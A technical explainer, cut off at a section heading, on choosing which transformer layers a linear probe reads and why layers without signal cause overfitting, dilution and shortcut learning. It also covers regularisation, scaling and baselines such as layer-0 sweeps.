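# Choosing which transformer layers to probe, and what happens when a probe includes layers without signal

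## What a probe reads, and what a layer is

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes internally, to detect a concept, such as whether a statement is true or whether a reply is deceptive. Training the probe doesn't change the network. A large language model computes its activations in successive stages called layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta that appears often in this literature, has 32 layers, and each produces 4,096 numbers for every token (a short piece of text) the model processes. The model card of *Kimi K3*, a much larger open model from 2026, lists 93 layers with 7,168 numbers each.

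Anyone who trains a probe therefore has to decide which layers it reads. A single-layer probe takes the activations of one layer. An all-layer probe joins the activations of every layer into one long vector, which has 131,072 entries for Llama 3.1 8B and 666,624 for Kimi K3. Intermediate options include reading a few layers, or training one probe per layer and averaging their outputs (score averaging). The choice can matter because some layers may carry the concept better than others, and some may be layers without signal, from which no probe can read the concept better than chance on new data. Whether including these layers does any harm depends on what a layer contains and on what a probe measures.

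### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first breaks its text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. For example, the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came up earlier. A feed-forward network, usually called an MLP, then processes each token's vector separately.

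Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, so that every token has a running vector which grows by addition from layer to layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which layers communicate. If h_l is the stream as it enters layer l, and a_l and m_l are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP parts, then

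h_(l+1) = h_l + a_l + m_l

The activation after any layer is the token's embedding plus everything the layers up to that point have added. What a layer adds stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it.

Neighbouring layers therefore hold much the same vector. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, tracked each of the vector's 4,096 coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B across 1,000 text samples, measuring twice per layer. Correlations between successive measurements were above 0.8 in the earliest layers and rose in later ones. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports cosine similarities (1 means that two vectors point the same way) above 0.95 between adjacent layers late in the network. Cosine similarity can overstate how alike two layers are, because vectors that share a large constant component score high even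 if they otherwise differ. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, subtracted each layer's average activation before comparing, and still found adjacent layers fairly similar, more so in larger models.

Later layers also tend to change the stream less. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the size of each layer's addition relative to the stream it is added to in Llama 3.1 70B. This relative size dropped sharply around the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers.

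32 layers are far from 32 independent measurements. If a probe already reads layer 20, layer 21 gives it mostly a copy, plus whatever layer 21 added. That small addition may still matter most, since a direction can make up a tiny share of a vector's length and still separate two classes perfectly. Lawson and colleagues also found that activation vectors grow longer with depth, so raw values from different layers are not directly comparable when joined into one vector.

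Models differ in their number of layers, so researchers often give a layer's position as its relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 14 of 32 and layer 21 of 48 both have a relative depth of about 0.44. There is some evidence to justify comparing layers this way. When Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from the layers of a shallower Qwen model to those of a deeper one, layers at the same relative depth matched best.

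Some recent models don't use a plain running sum. DeepSeek (2026) lists "hyper-connections" among the changes in its V4 model, and Kimi (2026) built Kimi K3 with "Attention Residuals". *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that hyper-connections maintain several parallel streams, while Attention Residuals feed each layer a learned weighted mixture of the embedding and all earlier outputs. In such models, it is less obvious which vector counts as a layer's activation, and the similarity figures from older designs may not apply.

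### From many tokens to one activation

A text of T tokens produces T activations at every layer, but a probe that classifies whole texts needs only one. The usual choice is the last token's activation. In these models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token can draw on the entire text. The main alternative is to average the activations of all tokens, h̄ = (1/T) Σ h_t. The linear probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) score every token and average the scores. For a linear probe, this equals the score of h̄, because the average of weighted sums is the weighted sum of the average.

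The choice of token affects how much signal a probe finds at each layer. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two large models to tell rhetorical questions from sincere ones. With the simplest kind of probe, averaging over tokens and using the last token worked about equally well in early layers, but the last token worked better in deeper ones. They suggest that averaging pools the context at once, whereas the last token needs several layers of attention to collect it. A layer that appears to have no signal at the last token may therefore show some under averaging.

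### The linear probe and two ways to train it

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the activation h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w·h + b

The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it. The constant b only shifts the point where the probe switches from "no" to "yes".

Logistic regression converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1 and optimises w and b so that these probabilities fit the training labels as closely as possible. The mean difference method finds w without optimisation. It sets w = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average activation of the positive examples and μ₀ is that of the negative examples.

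The two can point in quite different directions, because the mean difference ignores how widely the examples of each class scatter. Suppose activations have two coordinates, the class averages differ by 1 in both, and the variance within each class is 4 in the first coordinate and 0.25 in the second. The mean difference weights both coordinates equally, so its score includes all the noise in the first. The best linear classifier divides each weight by the variance, so it weights the second coordinate sixteen times as heavily as the first. If the scatter is Gaussian, a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one about 75% of the time with the mean difference and 93% of the time with the best linear classifier.

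Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write this adjustment in general form as w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the covariance within the classes, I is the identity matrix and λ controls how much Σ affects the direction. When λ is very large, the direction is close to that of the mean difference. With enough data of this Gaussian kind, logistic regression finds the fully adjusted direction (λ = 0). With fewer examples than coordinates, as is usual for probes, Σ has no inverse, and a logistic probe with a weak penalty instead tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes of training examples.

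In practice the trained probe often does better than the mean difference, though not reliably. Yao and colleagues found that logistic regression clearly outperformed the mean difference on one of their two datasets, but only slightly on the other, which had just 384 training texts. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical question answering, found that the two methods performed about equally except in one register, labelled "note", where the mean difference did better in all four models. A direction fitted closely to one kind of text may perform less well when the text changes.

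### Held-out data, regularisation and AUROC

A probe's performance on its training examples means little. With more coordinates than examples, there are almost always weights that separate the training set perfectly, even if the labels are random. Such a probe has overfitted and will fail on new text, so researchers test probes on data they didn't use for training. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, sampled 50,000 ordinary sentences and made ungrammatical partners for them by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained the probe on 80% of this data and used the other 20%, the development set, to choose the layer and the probe's settings. They then tested it on separate collections of sentences with human judgements, which they had not used in either step.

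Regularisation is the standard defence during training. Wang and colleagues minimise

(average error on the training labels) + α‖w‖²

where the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives the correct label, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Each weight must now earn its size by reducing the error. A large α keeps the weights small and turns the logistic direction towards the mean difference, while a small α leaves more room for fitting accidents of the sample. A variant that penalises absolute values instead of squares sets most weights to exactly zero. How well any of this holds up as the number of inputs grows is a statistical question of its own, and it bears directly on all-layer probes.

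The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose a truthfulness probe gives three true statements the scores 2.1, 0.8 and 0.3, and two false ones the scores 0.5 and −1.0. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, all except 0.3 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC requires no threshold, so b does not affect it, and class imbalance does not distort it the way it distorts accuracy. It does need a decent number of examples, because with only these five statements, random scores would reach 0.83 or better one time in five.

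### Why depth can help when nothing new comes in

Probing a network layer by layer goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), who likened probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They worked with image classifiers. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, a probe after the first block of layers misclassified 94% of held-out photographs. The error rate fell to 76% after the seventh block and 31% after the sixteenth, rising slightly only once along the way.

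This appears to contradict the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory which states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z cannot contain more information about X than Y does. The photograph enters only at the first layer, and each later layer works only from the output of the one before it, so the deepest layer cannot contain more information about the photograph than the first.

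Alain and Bengio answer that a probe measures how much of the concept a weighted sum can extract, rather than information in this sense. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each either 1 or −1, and the concept is present exactly when they are equal. The activation determines the concept, yet every linear probe scores an AUROC of 0.5 on it. If the next layer multiplies the two coordinates and adds the product to the stream as a third, a probe can read the concept perfectly from that third coordinate, although the layer has added no information.

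*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes the idea precise. It fixes a family of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and defines usable information as the drop in the best achievable prediction error (measured in the same logarithmic units as above) when those predictors can see the activation. Computation can increase this quantity, as in the paper's example of an intercepted encrypted message. Decrypting the message adds no information in the classical sense but makes its contents usable to the reader. *Conditional probing* (2021) applied the same definition to probes.

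In a language model, the inequality holds for the activations of all tokens together, but a probe usually reads one token, and attention brings that token information from the others. This may explain some of the improvement with depth, though probably not the main part. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for practically any setting of a model's weights, two different prompts lead to different last-token activations. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts in six models and found no pair with identical activations at any layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance grew from 0.001 after the first layer to 0.620 after the last. In principle, then, the whole prompt can be recovered even from layers where a linear probe finds nothing. A "layer without signal" lacks a signal that the probe can use, and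 a probe at chance does not prove that the model has discarded the concept.

Better probe accuracy in deeper layers doesn't prove that a model has learned the concept. Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before any training, and its random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. They also found that accuracy climbed steadily towards the last layer, partly because they probed for the categories the network was being trained to output. That training directly pushes the last layer to make those categories linearly separable. Most work on language models lacks this cause, since next-word prediction doesn't directly push the last layer to separate true from false statements or grammatical from ungrammatical ones. Wang and colleagues found that grammaticality was generally easiest to read from the middle layers.

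In the same paper, Alain and Bengio built a deliberately unwieldy 128-layer network with a shortcut that let the input bypass the first half. The network learned its task, but probes showed that the bypassed layers carried no useful signal, even though their weights were not zero.

Alain and Bengio judged it premature to use "multi-layer probes", by which they meant probes that are small neural networks with hidden layers of their own, not linear probes that read several layers of the model. Training a linear probe is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. A probe with hidden layers lacks that guarantee, so a bad score may reflect bad training.

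### Reading, steering and ablation

A researcher can use a direction w in three ways. Reading computes the score w·h without changing the activations. Steering adds a multiple of w to the activations while the model runs, to see whether the behaviour appears. Ablation removes the activations' component along w, to see whether the behaviour disappears. Reading can succeed with any direction that correlates with the concept, but the results of steering and ablation depend on what later layers do with the altered activations.

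## Why layers without signal can harm a probe

An all-layer probe can match any single-layer probe by giving zero weight to every other layer. With unlimited training data, extra layers therefore can't hurt performance on text like the training data. But a researcher has to estimate the weights from a limited number of labelled examples. An all-layer probe on Llama 3.1 8B has 131,072 weights, while one of Yao and colleagues' rhetorical-question datasets had 384 training texts.

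### Why perfect training accuracy is uninformative

Take n examples with p inputs each and assign every example to one of two classes. There are 2^n ways to do this. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of these labellings a linear classifier without the constant b can reproduce perfectly, a result better known from his 1965 paper:

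C(n, p) = 2 × [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose p−1) ]

The only condition is that the points lie in general position, which means that any p or fewer of them are linearly independent.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. A labelling of the first n points that some hyperplane separates yields two labellings of n+1 points if one of the hyperplanes that produce it passes through the new point, because a tiny shift can put that point in either class. Otherwise it yields only one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so C(n, p−1) of the old labellings yield two. Hence C(n+1, p) = C(n, p) + C(n, p−1), and applying this repeatedly gives the sum above.

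When n is no larger than p, the sum covers every term of the binomial expansion, so C(n, p) equals 2^n and a linear probe can reproduce every possible labelling, including random ones. At n = 2p it can reproduce exactly half of them. The constant b counts as an additional input that always equals 1, so the four corners of a square have p = 3, and the formula gives 14 of 16 labellings. The two that a linear probe cannot reproduce give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels, as in the earlier example of a concept that is present when two coordinates are equal.

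With thousands of inputs, the change from separable to inseparable is abrupt. A probe on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B can almost certainly separate 7,500 examples with random labels, and almost certainly can't separate 9,000. The chance of separation is one half at about 8,200 examples for one layer and about 262,000 for all 32. Uneven classes make separation easier. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, proved for Gaussian inputs that if 90% of the examples belong to one class, random labels become separable at about one input per four examples instead of one per two. One layer can then separate up to about 16,000 examples. They also proved that separation takes fewer inputs when the labels depend on the inputs.

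Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that a probe has found a concept, even for a single-layer probe if the dataset is small. Adding exact copies of a layer would not make this worse, because the copies violate general position, and a probe on 32 copies of a 4,096-dimensional vector can separate no more labellings than a probe on one. Neighbouring layers in a real model differ slightly, so a probe that combines them can separate more labellings, but it can exploit these differences only with large weights, which regularisation discourages.

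Cover also asked when the training examples determine the class of a new point. He called a point ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both fit the training data put it in different classes. For random labels and many inputs, his formulas imply that nearly every new point is ambiguous up to two training examples per input, and that half still are at three. Cover noted that this ignores the tendency of class members to cluster and of training methods to place the hyperplane in the middle of the gap between classes, both of which help in practice.

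A probe that fits its training data perfectly can still predict new data well. Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, simulated probes trained on 50 examples, with every input carrying the same small amount of signal. As they added inputs to each example, the probes still fit the training set perfectly, and the error on new data fell towards zero. They call this benign overfitting, a term from earlier work on regression. It depends on the added inputs carrying enough signal, so adding layers without signal does not produce it.

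### The cost of extra inputs

A simple model shows how large the harm can be. Suppose an activation is μ plus noise in the positive class and −μ plus noise in the negative class, where each of the p inputs has independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. A probe with the exact direction μ would have accuracy Φ(Δ) on new examples, where Δ = ‖μ‖ is the length of μ and Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below z. For Δ = 2, this ceiling on accuracy is 97.7%.

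The researcher doesn't know μ and estimates it from n examples, half of them in each class. With labels y_i of 1 and −1, the estimate is

w = (1/n) Σ y_i h_i = μ + e

This is half the mean difference and has the same direction. The error e has variance 1/n in each input, so its squared length is about p/n. A new positive example μ + z, where z is its noise, gets the score w·μ + w·z. The first term is close to Δ², because e is nearly perpendicular to μ. The second is noise with standard deviation ‖w‖, which is about √(Δ² + p/n). The probe is right when the sum is positive, so

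accuracy ≈ Φ( Δ² / √(Δ² + p/n) )

Only informative inputs contribute to the signal Δ², but p is the total number of inputs. Each input without signal therefore adds 1/n to the sum under the root and leaves the numerator unchanged.

With 1,000 examples and one informative layer of 4,096 inputs, p/n is 4.1 and accuracy is about 92%. Adding 31 layers of pure noise raises p/n to 131 and lowers accuracy to about 63%. With 100,000 examples, the same 32-layer probe reaches about 96%. Accuracy depends on p and n only through their ratio, so adding the 31 layers lowers it as much as cutting the one-layer probe's training set from 1,000 examples to 31.

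The same reasoning gives the training accuracy. Each training example contributed to w, which raises that example's score by about p/n, so the accuracy is Φ(√(Δ² + p/n)).

| Layers the probe reads | Examples | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new data | AUROC on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 informative | 1,000 | 99.8% | 92% | 0.98 |
| 1 informative, 31 noise | 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 0.69 |
| 1 informative, 31 noise | 100,000 | 98.9% | 96% | 0.99 |
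| 32 informative, independent noise | 1,000 | 100% | nearly 100% | 1.00 |
| 32 copies of one informative layer | 1,000 | 99.8% | 92% | 0.98 |

Layers without signal improve a probe's accuracy on its training set but greatly reduce its accuracy on new data. A researcher who compared probes with and without these layers by training accuracy would choose the wrong one.

### Independent layers, copies and what lies between

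The last two rows of the table change the assumption about the other 31 layers. If all 32 layers carry equal signal with independent noise, Δ² grows from 4 to 128, far more than the noise term, and errors practically disappear. If all 32 are copies of one another, each produces the same score, so their sum is 32 times one layer's score and the probe's decisions don't change.

With independent noise, the all-layer probe can outperform a single-layer probe even if some layers carry no signal. Suppose that k of the 32 layers are informative, so that Δ² = 4k. At 1,000 examples, the all-layer probe reaches about 91% for k = 4 and 95% for k = 5. A probe on a single informative layer reaches about 92%, so the all-layer probe needs at least five informative layers to do better.

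Real layers lie between these cases, because neighbouring layers share much of both their signal and their noise. The example is also a simplification because activations aren't exactly Gaussian, and their inputs are correlated and differ in variance. Still, there is some support for such models. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) applied formulas for Gaussian mixtures to real data and found them a good stand-in for real classification tasks.

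Shared noise can even make a layer without signal useful. For example, a coordinate's early value might be pure noise with variance 1, to which a later layer adds the concept, as +0.5 or −0.5, and fresh noise with standard deviation 0.25. A probe on the early layer alone is at chance, and one on the later layer alone is about 69% accurate. Subtracting the early value from the later one removes the shared noise and raises accuracy to 97.7%. This situation is plausible because layers add to the residual stream in the same way. A mean-difference probe can't learn the subtraction, because the class averages in the early layer are equal and its weight there is therefore zero, apart from estimation error. A probe that adjusts for covariance can learn it, given enough examples to estimate how the two layers vary together.

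### Noise accumulation

Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, studied this problem in tumour classification, where a study may measure thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. One of their theorems gives the accuracy formula above when the classes are of equal size. They analysed the independence rule, which divides each coordinate of the mean difference by that coordinate's variance and ignores correlations. Each coordinate's average may be accurate enough by itself, but the errors add up over thousands of coordinates, which they call noise accumulation. They proved that in the worst case the rule does no better than guessing unless the total signal, measured like Δ², grows at least as fast as √(p/n). A 2009 review, *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, describes the trade-off when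 only the first s inputs are useful. The signal stops growing after those s inputs, while the penalty for using all p inputs is √p.

Fan and Fan simulated data with 4,500 inputs, of which about 90 carried signal, many only weakly. They trained on 30 examples per class and averaged the results over 100 repetitions, each with 400 test examples. With all 4,500 inputs, the error rate was 25.2%. They then ranked the inputs by a two-sample t-statistic, which is the difference between the class averages divided by its standard error, and kept only the top ones. The lowest error rate was 1.3%. When they ranked the inputs by true signal, which a researcher never knows, it was 0.2%. A rule that chose the number of inputs from the training data kept about 30 on average and had an error rate of 1.5%. Selecting inputs from noisy data therefore reduced accuracy a little, but far less than using all the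 inputs did.

Fan and Fan also tested the method on real cancer data. Trained on 38 leukaemia samples with 7,129 genes each, it kept 11 genes and misclassified one of 34 test samples. On prostate cancer, it kept two of about 12,600 genes and misclassified nine of 34 test samples, so selecting features does not guarantee a good classifier.

Fan and Fan also note that an input can be worth dropping even if it carries signal, when that signal is faint enough. By the formula, adding a second layer of the same width with independent noise to the example's informative layer (Δ = 2, 1,000 examples) helps the mean-difference probe only if the second layer's own Δ exceeds about 1.06. A probe trained only on a layer at this threshold would reach 69% accuracy on new data. A layer just below the threshold adds more noise than signal, even though a probe trained on it alone would do clearly better than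 chance. A method that gave the weaker layer a smaller weight could still gain from it.

### How the number of examples must grow

A regularised probe may ignore irrelevant layers better than the crude mean difference does, but this depends heavily on the type of regularisation. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) compares L2 regularisation, the penalty on squared weights introduced earlier, with L1, which penalises absolute weights instead. For logistic regression with L1, Ng proved that the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs, provided that a small set of inputs suffices to predict the label. With L2, it grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs in the worst case, even if a single input determines the label.

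Going from one layer to 32 multiplies the number of inputs by 32, from 2^12 to 2^17, but raises the logarithm of that number by only 42%.

The difference comes from a property that Ng calls rotational invariance. A training method has it if rotating all the training and test examples in the same way leaves its predictions unchanged. Logistic regression with L2 has this property because rotating w along with the inputs preserves both the products w·h and the length of w. A rotation could mix all 32 layers into each of the 131,072 inputs, and the L2 probe would make the same predictions. The probe therefore makes no use of the fact that the inputs come in layers, or that most of the layers may be irrelevant.

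Support vector machines, which are linear classifiers of the same rotationally invariant kind, have performed well in very high dimensions, but Ng argues that their performance depends on the gap between the classes relative to the spread of the data. Irrelevant inputs increase the spread without changing the gap. In the worked example, the class averages stay 4 apart while the typical distance between two examples rises from about 91 with one layer to about 512 with 32.

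Ng tested the theory with 100 training examples and up to 1,000 inputs, only one of which mattered. He used 30% of the examples to choose the strength of the penalty. With the L2 penalty, the error rate quickly approached 50% as the number of inputs grew, while with L1 it hardly changed. L1 also did better when three inputs were relevant, and when relevance declined exponentially from one input to the next.

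Later work makes the result less dependent on the worst case. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) proves that when yes-or-no labels depend on few inputs, every rotationally invariant method has an excess loss of at least the order of (p−1)/n, practically the same ratio as in the accuracy formula. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) describes an experiment on Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images. An ordinary network and a variant without rotational invariance both reached 85% accuracy on the original images. When random pixels were added, doubling the number of inputs, the ordinary network had more trouble ignoring them than the variant did.

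Ng's argument for L1 assumes that a few inputs suffice, which may not hold for probes. L1 is well suited to an irrelevant layer, which is a block of 4,096 irrelevant inputs. But within an informative layer, a concept may be spread over thousands of coordinates instead of stored in a few.

### What each penalty does to a whole layer

The worked example shows what each penalty does to a layer without signal. It finds the weights w that minimise ½‖w − v‖² plus a penalty, where v is the estimated mean difference from above, before any penalty. This problem is simpler than logistic regression and has an exact solution for each penalty.

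With the L2 penalty (α/2)‖w‖², the solution is w = v/(1 + α). Every weight shrinks by the same factor, in both informative and noise layers, so the direction and the 63% accuracy are the same for any α. Wang and Thrampoulidis found a closely related result for ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with an L2 penalty. If no direction of the data has much more variance than the rest, a stronger penalty always lowers the error, and in the limit the probe performs like the mean difference. Ridge regression can therefore approach 63% in the example but can't exceed it. Wang and Thrampoulidis note that Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) had reported a similar finding for noise of equal variance in all directions, in *The Role of Regularization in Classification of High-dimensional Noisy Gaussian Mixture*.

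However, when one direction had far more variance than the others, Wang and Thrampoulidis found that the error first fell and then rose as they strengthened the penalty, in simulations with 100 examples and 200 inputs. A strong penalty moves the probe's weights towards the difference between the class means, so the noisy direction affects the score. With a weak penalty, the probe can avoid that direction. No single L2 strength is safe for all layers, so researchers have to tune it on held-out data.

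L1 reduces the size of each weight by a fixed amount t and sets it to zero if it was smaller than t. The effect depends on how the informative layer stores the concept. In the example, the estimation error of each weight has a standard deviation of 0.032. If the whole signal is in one coordinate, that coordinate's weight is about 2, and setting t to 0.16 removes nearly all the noise and brings the accuracy close to the 97.7% ceiling. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* likewise found that L1 improved classification in a case where the class averages differed in few inputs. If the signal is instead spread evenly over the layer's 4,096 coordinates, each has a true weight of 0.031, no larger than the typical error, so any t large enough to remove the noise also removes most of the signal.

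A group penalty treats each layer as a unit. It adds α Σ ‖w_l‖, where w_l is the block of weights for layer l and the length is not squared. The solution multiplies each block by 1 − α/‖v_l‖, or sets the whole block to zero if ‖v_l‖ is smaller than α. In the example, a noise layer's block has a length of about 2.02, with a standard deviation of only 0.02 across layers, because the errors of 4,096 weights average out. The informative layer's block has a length of about 2.85. An α of 2.2 therefore removes all 31 noise layers and keeps the informative one, and accuracy returns to 92% even if the signal is spread evenly. The errors within the informative layer remain, since the penalty shrinks all its coordinates by the same factor.

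Real layers are harder to separate because neighbouring layers resemble each other. Zou warns in *Regularization and Variable Selection via the Elastic Net* that L1 can give poor results when inputs far outnumber examples or are highly correlated, and an all-layer probe usually meets both conditions. With exact copies of a layer, the L1 and group penalties stay the same however the weight is divided among the copies, so small chance variations in the data can determine which copy a probe uses. If a probe keeps one of several similar layers, that is only weak evidence that the layer has more signal than the others.

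L2 regularisation always divides the weight evenly among copies of a feature. If 32 copies each take 1/32 of a weight, the sum of squares is 1/32 of what it was. When the layers are similar, an all-layer probe therefore has a smaller penalty than a single-layer probe that gives the same score with the same α. Comparing the two at one fixed α mixes the effect of extra layers with the effect of weaker regularisation.

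### Scale and standardisation

All these calculations assume that the noise is the same size in every layer. Lawson and colleagues found that activations grow with depth, so joining raw layers into one vector gives the later layers more influence.

Scale drastically affects the mean difference, because multiplying a layer by c also multiplies its weights by c, and so its contribution to the score by c². In the example, adding only one noise layer of the same scale to the informative layer lowers accuracy from 92% to 87%. If the noise layer is ten times as large, accuracy drops to 51%. If the informative layer is ten times as large instead, accuracy stays at 92%, since the noise layer hardly affects the score. Joining layers without rescaling them therefore unintentionally favors the larger layers, whether or not they are informative.

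A logistic probe can compensate for a layer's larger activations by giving them smaller weights, but smaller weights also incur a smaller regularization penalty. If a layer's activations are ten times as large, weights one tenth as large have the same effect on the score, with a hundredth of the L2 penalty or a tenth of the L1 penalty. The probe therefore relies more on layers with larger activations, even if other layers carry the concept equally well.

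Raw activation scales can differ greatly between models. Sadeghi and Becker found an average within-class variance of about 0.01 per coordinate in Llama 3.1 8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Google's Gemma 3 12B. They compared one layer per model, so this doesn't show how scales differ among the layers of the same model. To correct for scale, they expressed the regularisation strength λ as a multiple of the average variance. A researcher can correct for differences between layers in a similar way, by dividing each layer's activations by the square root of that layer's average variance before joining the layers.

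This keeps the proportions within a layer. Ordinary standardisation goes further, subtracting the training average from each coordinate and dividing by that coordinate's standard deviation. The mean difference on standardised inputs is the independence rule of Fan and Fan. Standardisation shrinks coordinates with extremely high variance, but it also enlarges those that hardly vary and may contain little except noise.

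Either method brings the two-layer example back from 51% to 87%, but not to 92%, because equal scales favour neither the informative layer nor the one without signal. With 31 layers without signal, standardisation gives the 63% in the worked example. It removes an accidental preference among layers, but finding the informative ones still depends on the penalty or on the researcher, whose choice can introduce selection optimism.

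### Overfitting, dilution and shortcuts

Three different things can go wrong when a probe includes layers without signal, and they call for different remedies.

Overfitting produces a gap between training and held-out performance, such as the one between 100% and 63% in the table. More examples, fewer inputs or a penalty that suits the data reduce this gap.

Dilution means that noise outweighs the signal in the combined score. Overfitting often causes it, as in the worked example, where accidental weights add noise to the score. But it can also happen without overfitting. Suppose a researcher has one layer score that is right 97.7% of the time and 31 scores that are independent noise, rescales them all to the same variance, and takes their plain average. The average is right about 64% of the time, on both training and new data. More examples don't help, because the weights are fixed at 1/32.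 Giving the layer with signal more weight, or leaving out layers without it, does help.

In shortcut learning, the probe relies on a surface feature that happens to correlate with the concept in the training data. For example, true statements in a dataset might tend to be shorter than false ones, and some layers might make length easy to read. Sadeghi and Becker mention that a direction can predict a concept well because it uses variation that is only correlated with the concept. A layer that provides such a shortcut appears informative in the original dataset but has no signal on new data where the correlation is absent.

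Suppose one layer has a coordinate that reflects the concept, with averages of +1 and −1 in the two classes, and another has one that reflects text length, with averages of +2 and −2. Both have independent noise of variance 1. A probe on the concept coordinate alone is 84% accurate. The best linear probe on both coordinates gives length twice the weight of the concept and is 98.7% accurate on held-out examples from the same dataset. On new text where length is unrelated to the concept, its accuracy falls to 54%, while the concept-only probe remains 84% accurate.

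More training data from the same source would only make the probe more likely to weight length this way, because length does predict the labels there. Regularisation doesn't prevent this either, because it favours inputs that separate the training classes strongly with a small weight, and here that input is length. Held-out examples from the same dataset can't reveal the problem, so detecting it requires test data in which short statements are false as often as long ones.

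## What layer-by-layer sweeps find

How much a probe gains or loses by using every layer depends on how many layers carry the concept. Researchers usually measure this with a sweep, in which they train one probe per layer, test each on the same held-out examples, and plot performance against depth. Layer 0 usually means the token embeddings, before any attention or MLP has run. If the curve is high over most of the network, an all-layer probe adds few inputs without signal. If the curve has a single narrow peak, most of the added inputs are noise, and the losses calculated above apply.

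### The layer-0 baseline

Probes can be accurate at every layer and still reveal nothing about what the model does. *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer Google model. The first probe was trained on 144 prompts to tell positive from negative adjectives in fixed sentence templates, then tested on 48 prompts with adjectives that did not appear in training. Its test accuracy was 100% at layer 0 and through most of the network, dipping to about 96% in the deepest layers. "Glorious" and "wonderful" have similar embeddings, so a probe that has learned one can classify the other before the model has processed anything.

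Leung averaged activations over tokens. At layer 0 a token's activation depends only on the token itself, so the probe's score is

score = (1/T) Σ (w·e_t + b)

where e_t is the embedding of token t. Every word contributes the same amount wherever it appears, which makes the probe a weighted word count. If a word count already reaches the ceiling, the input contains the answer in a form that needs no further computation, and later layers have no room to improve on it. The model may still compute sentiment somewhere, but this dataset can't show where.

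In the second experiment, Leung chose labels that no word count can produce. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" are positive, while "terrible" and "not wonderful" are negative. The label depends on how the adjective and "not" combine, as in the earlier example of a concept that is present when two coordinates are equal, so accuracy at layer 0 was 50%. Over the next seven layers it was 59%, 64%, 56%, 73%, 88%, 97% and 98%, and from layer 8 onward it was 100%. With 64 test prompts, the dip from 64% to 56% amounts to five prompts. Here the curve does show the depth by which the model has combined the two words into a form that a linear probe can read.

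This baseline is much weaker for probes that read only the last token, because layer 0 then holds only that token's embedding. If all prompts end in the same token, the probe performs at chance there, even if other words give away the answer. A classifier trained on the text itself is then a better control. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used several such classifiers to check probes on Llama 3.1 8B that identify which capabilities a user's query requires. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probes were right 79% of the time about the property the wording was meant to disguise. Classifiers based on word counts, short word sequences and sentence embeddings all reached about 62%.

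Another control is to probe a different model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe that predicts which prompts trigger an unusual kind of response in a 70-billion-parameter model. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, then stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a 1-billion-parameter model that never gave such responses, apparently because the triggering prompts are more ambiguous. The probe on the small model therefore achieved 22 of the 37 percentage points by which the large model's best layer beat chance.

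### Plateaus, flat curves and valleys

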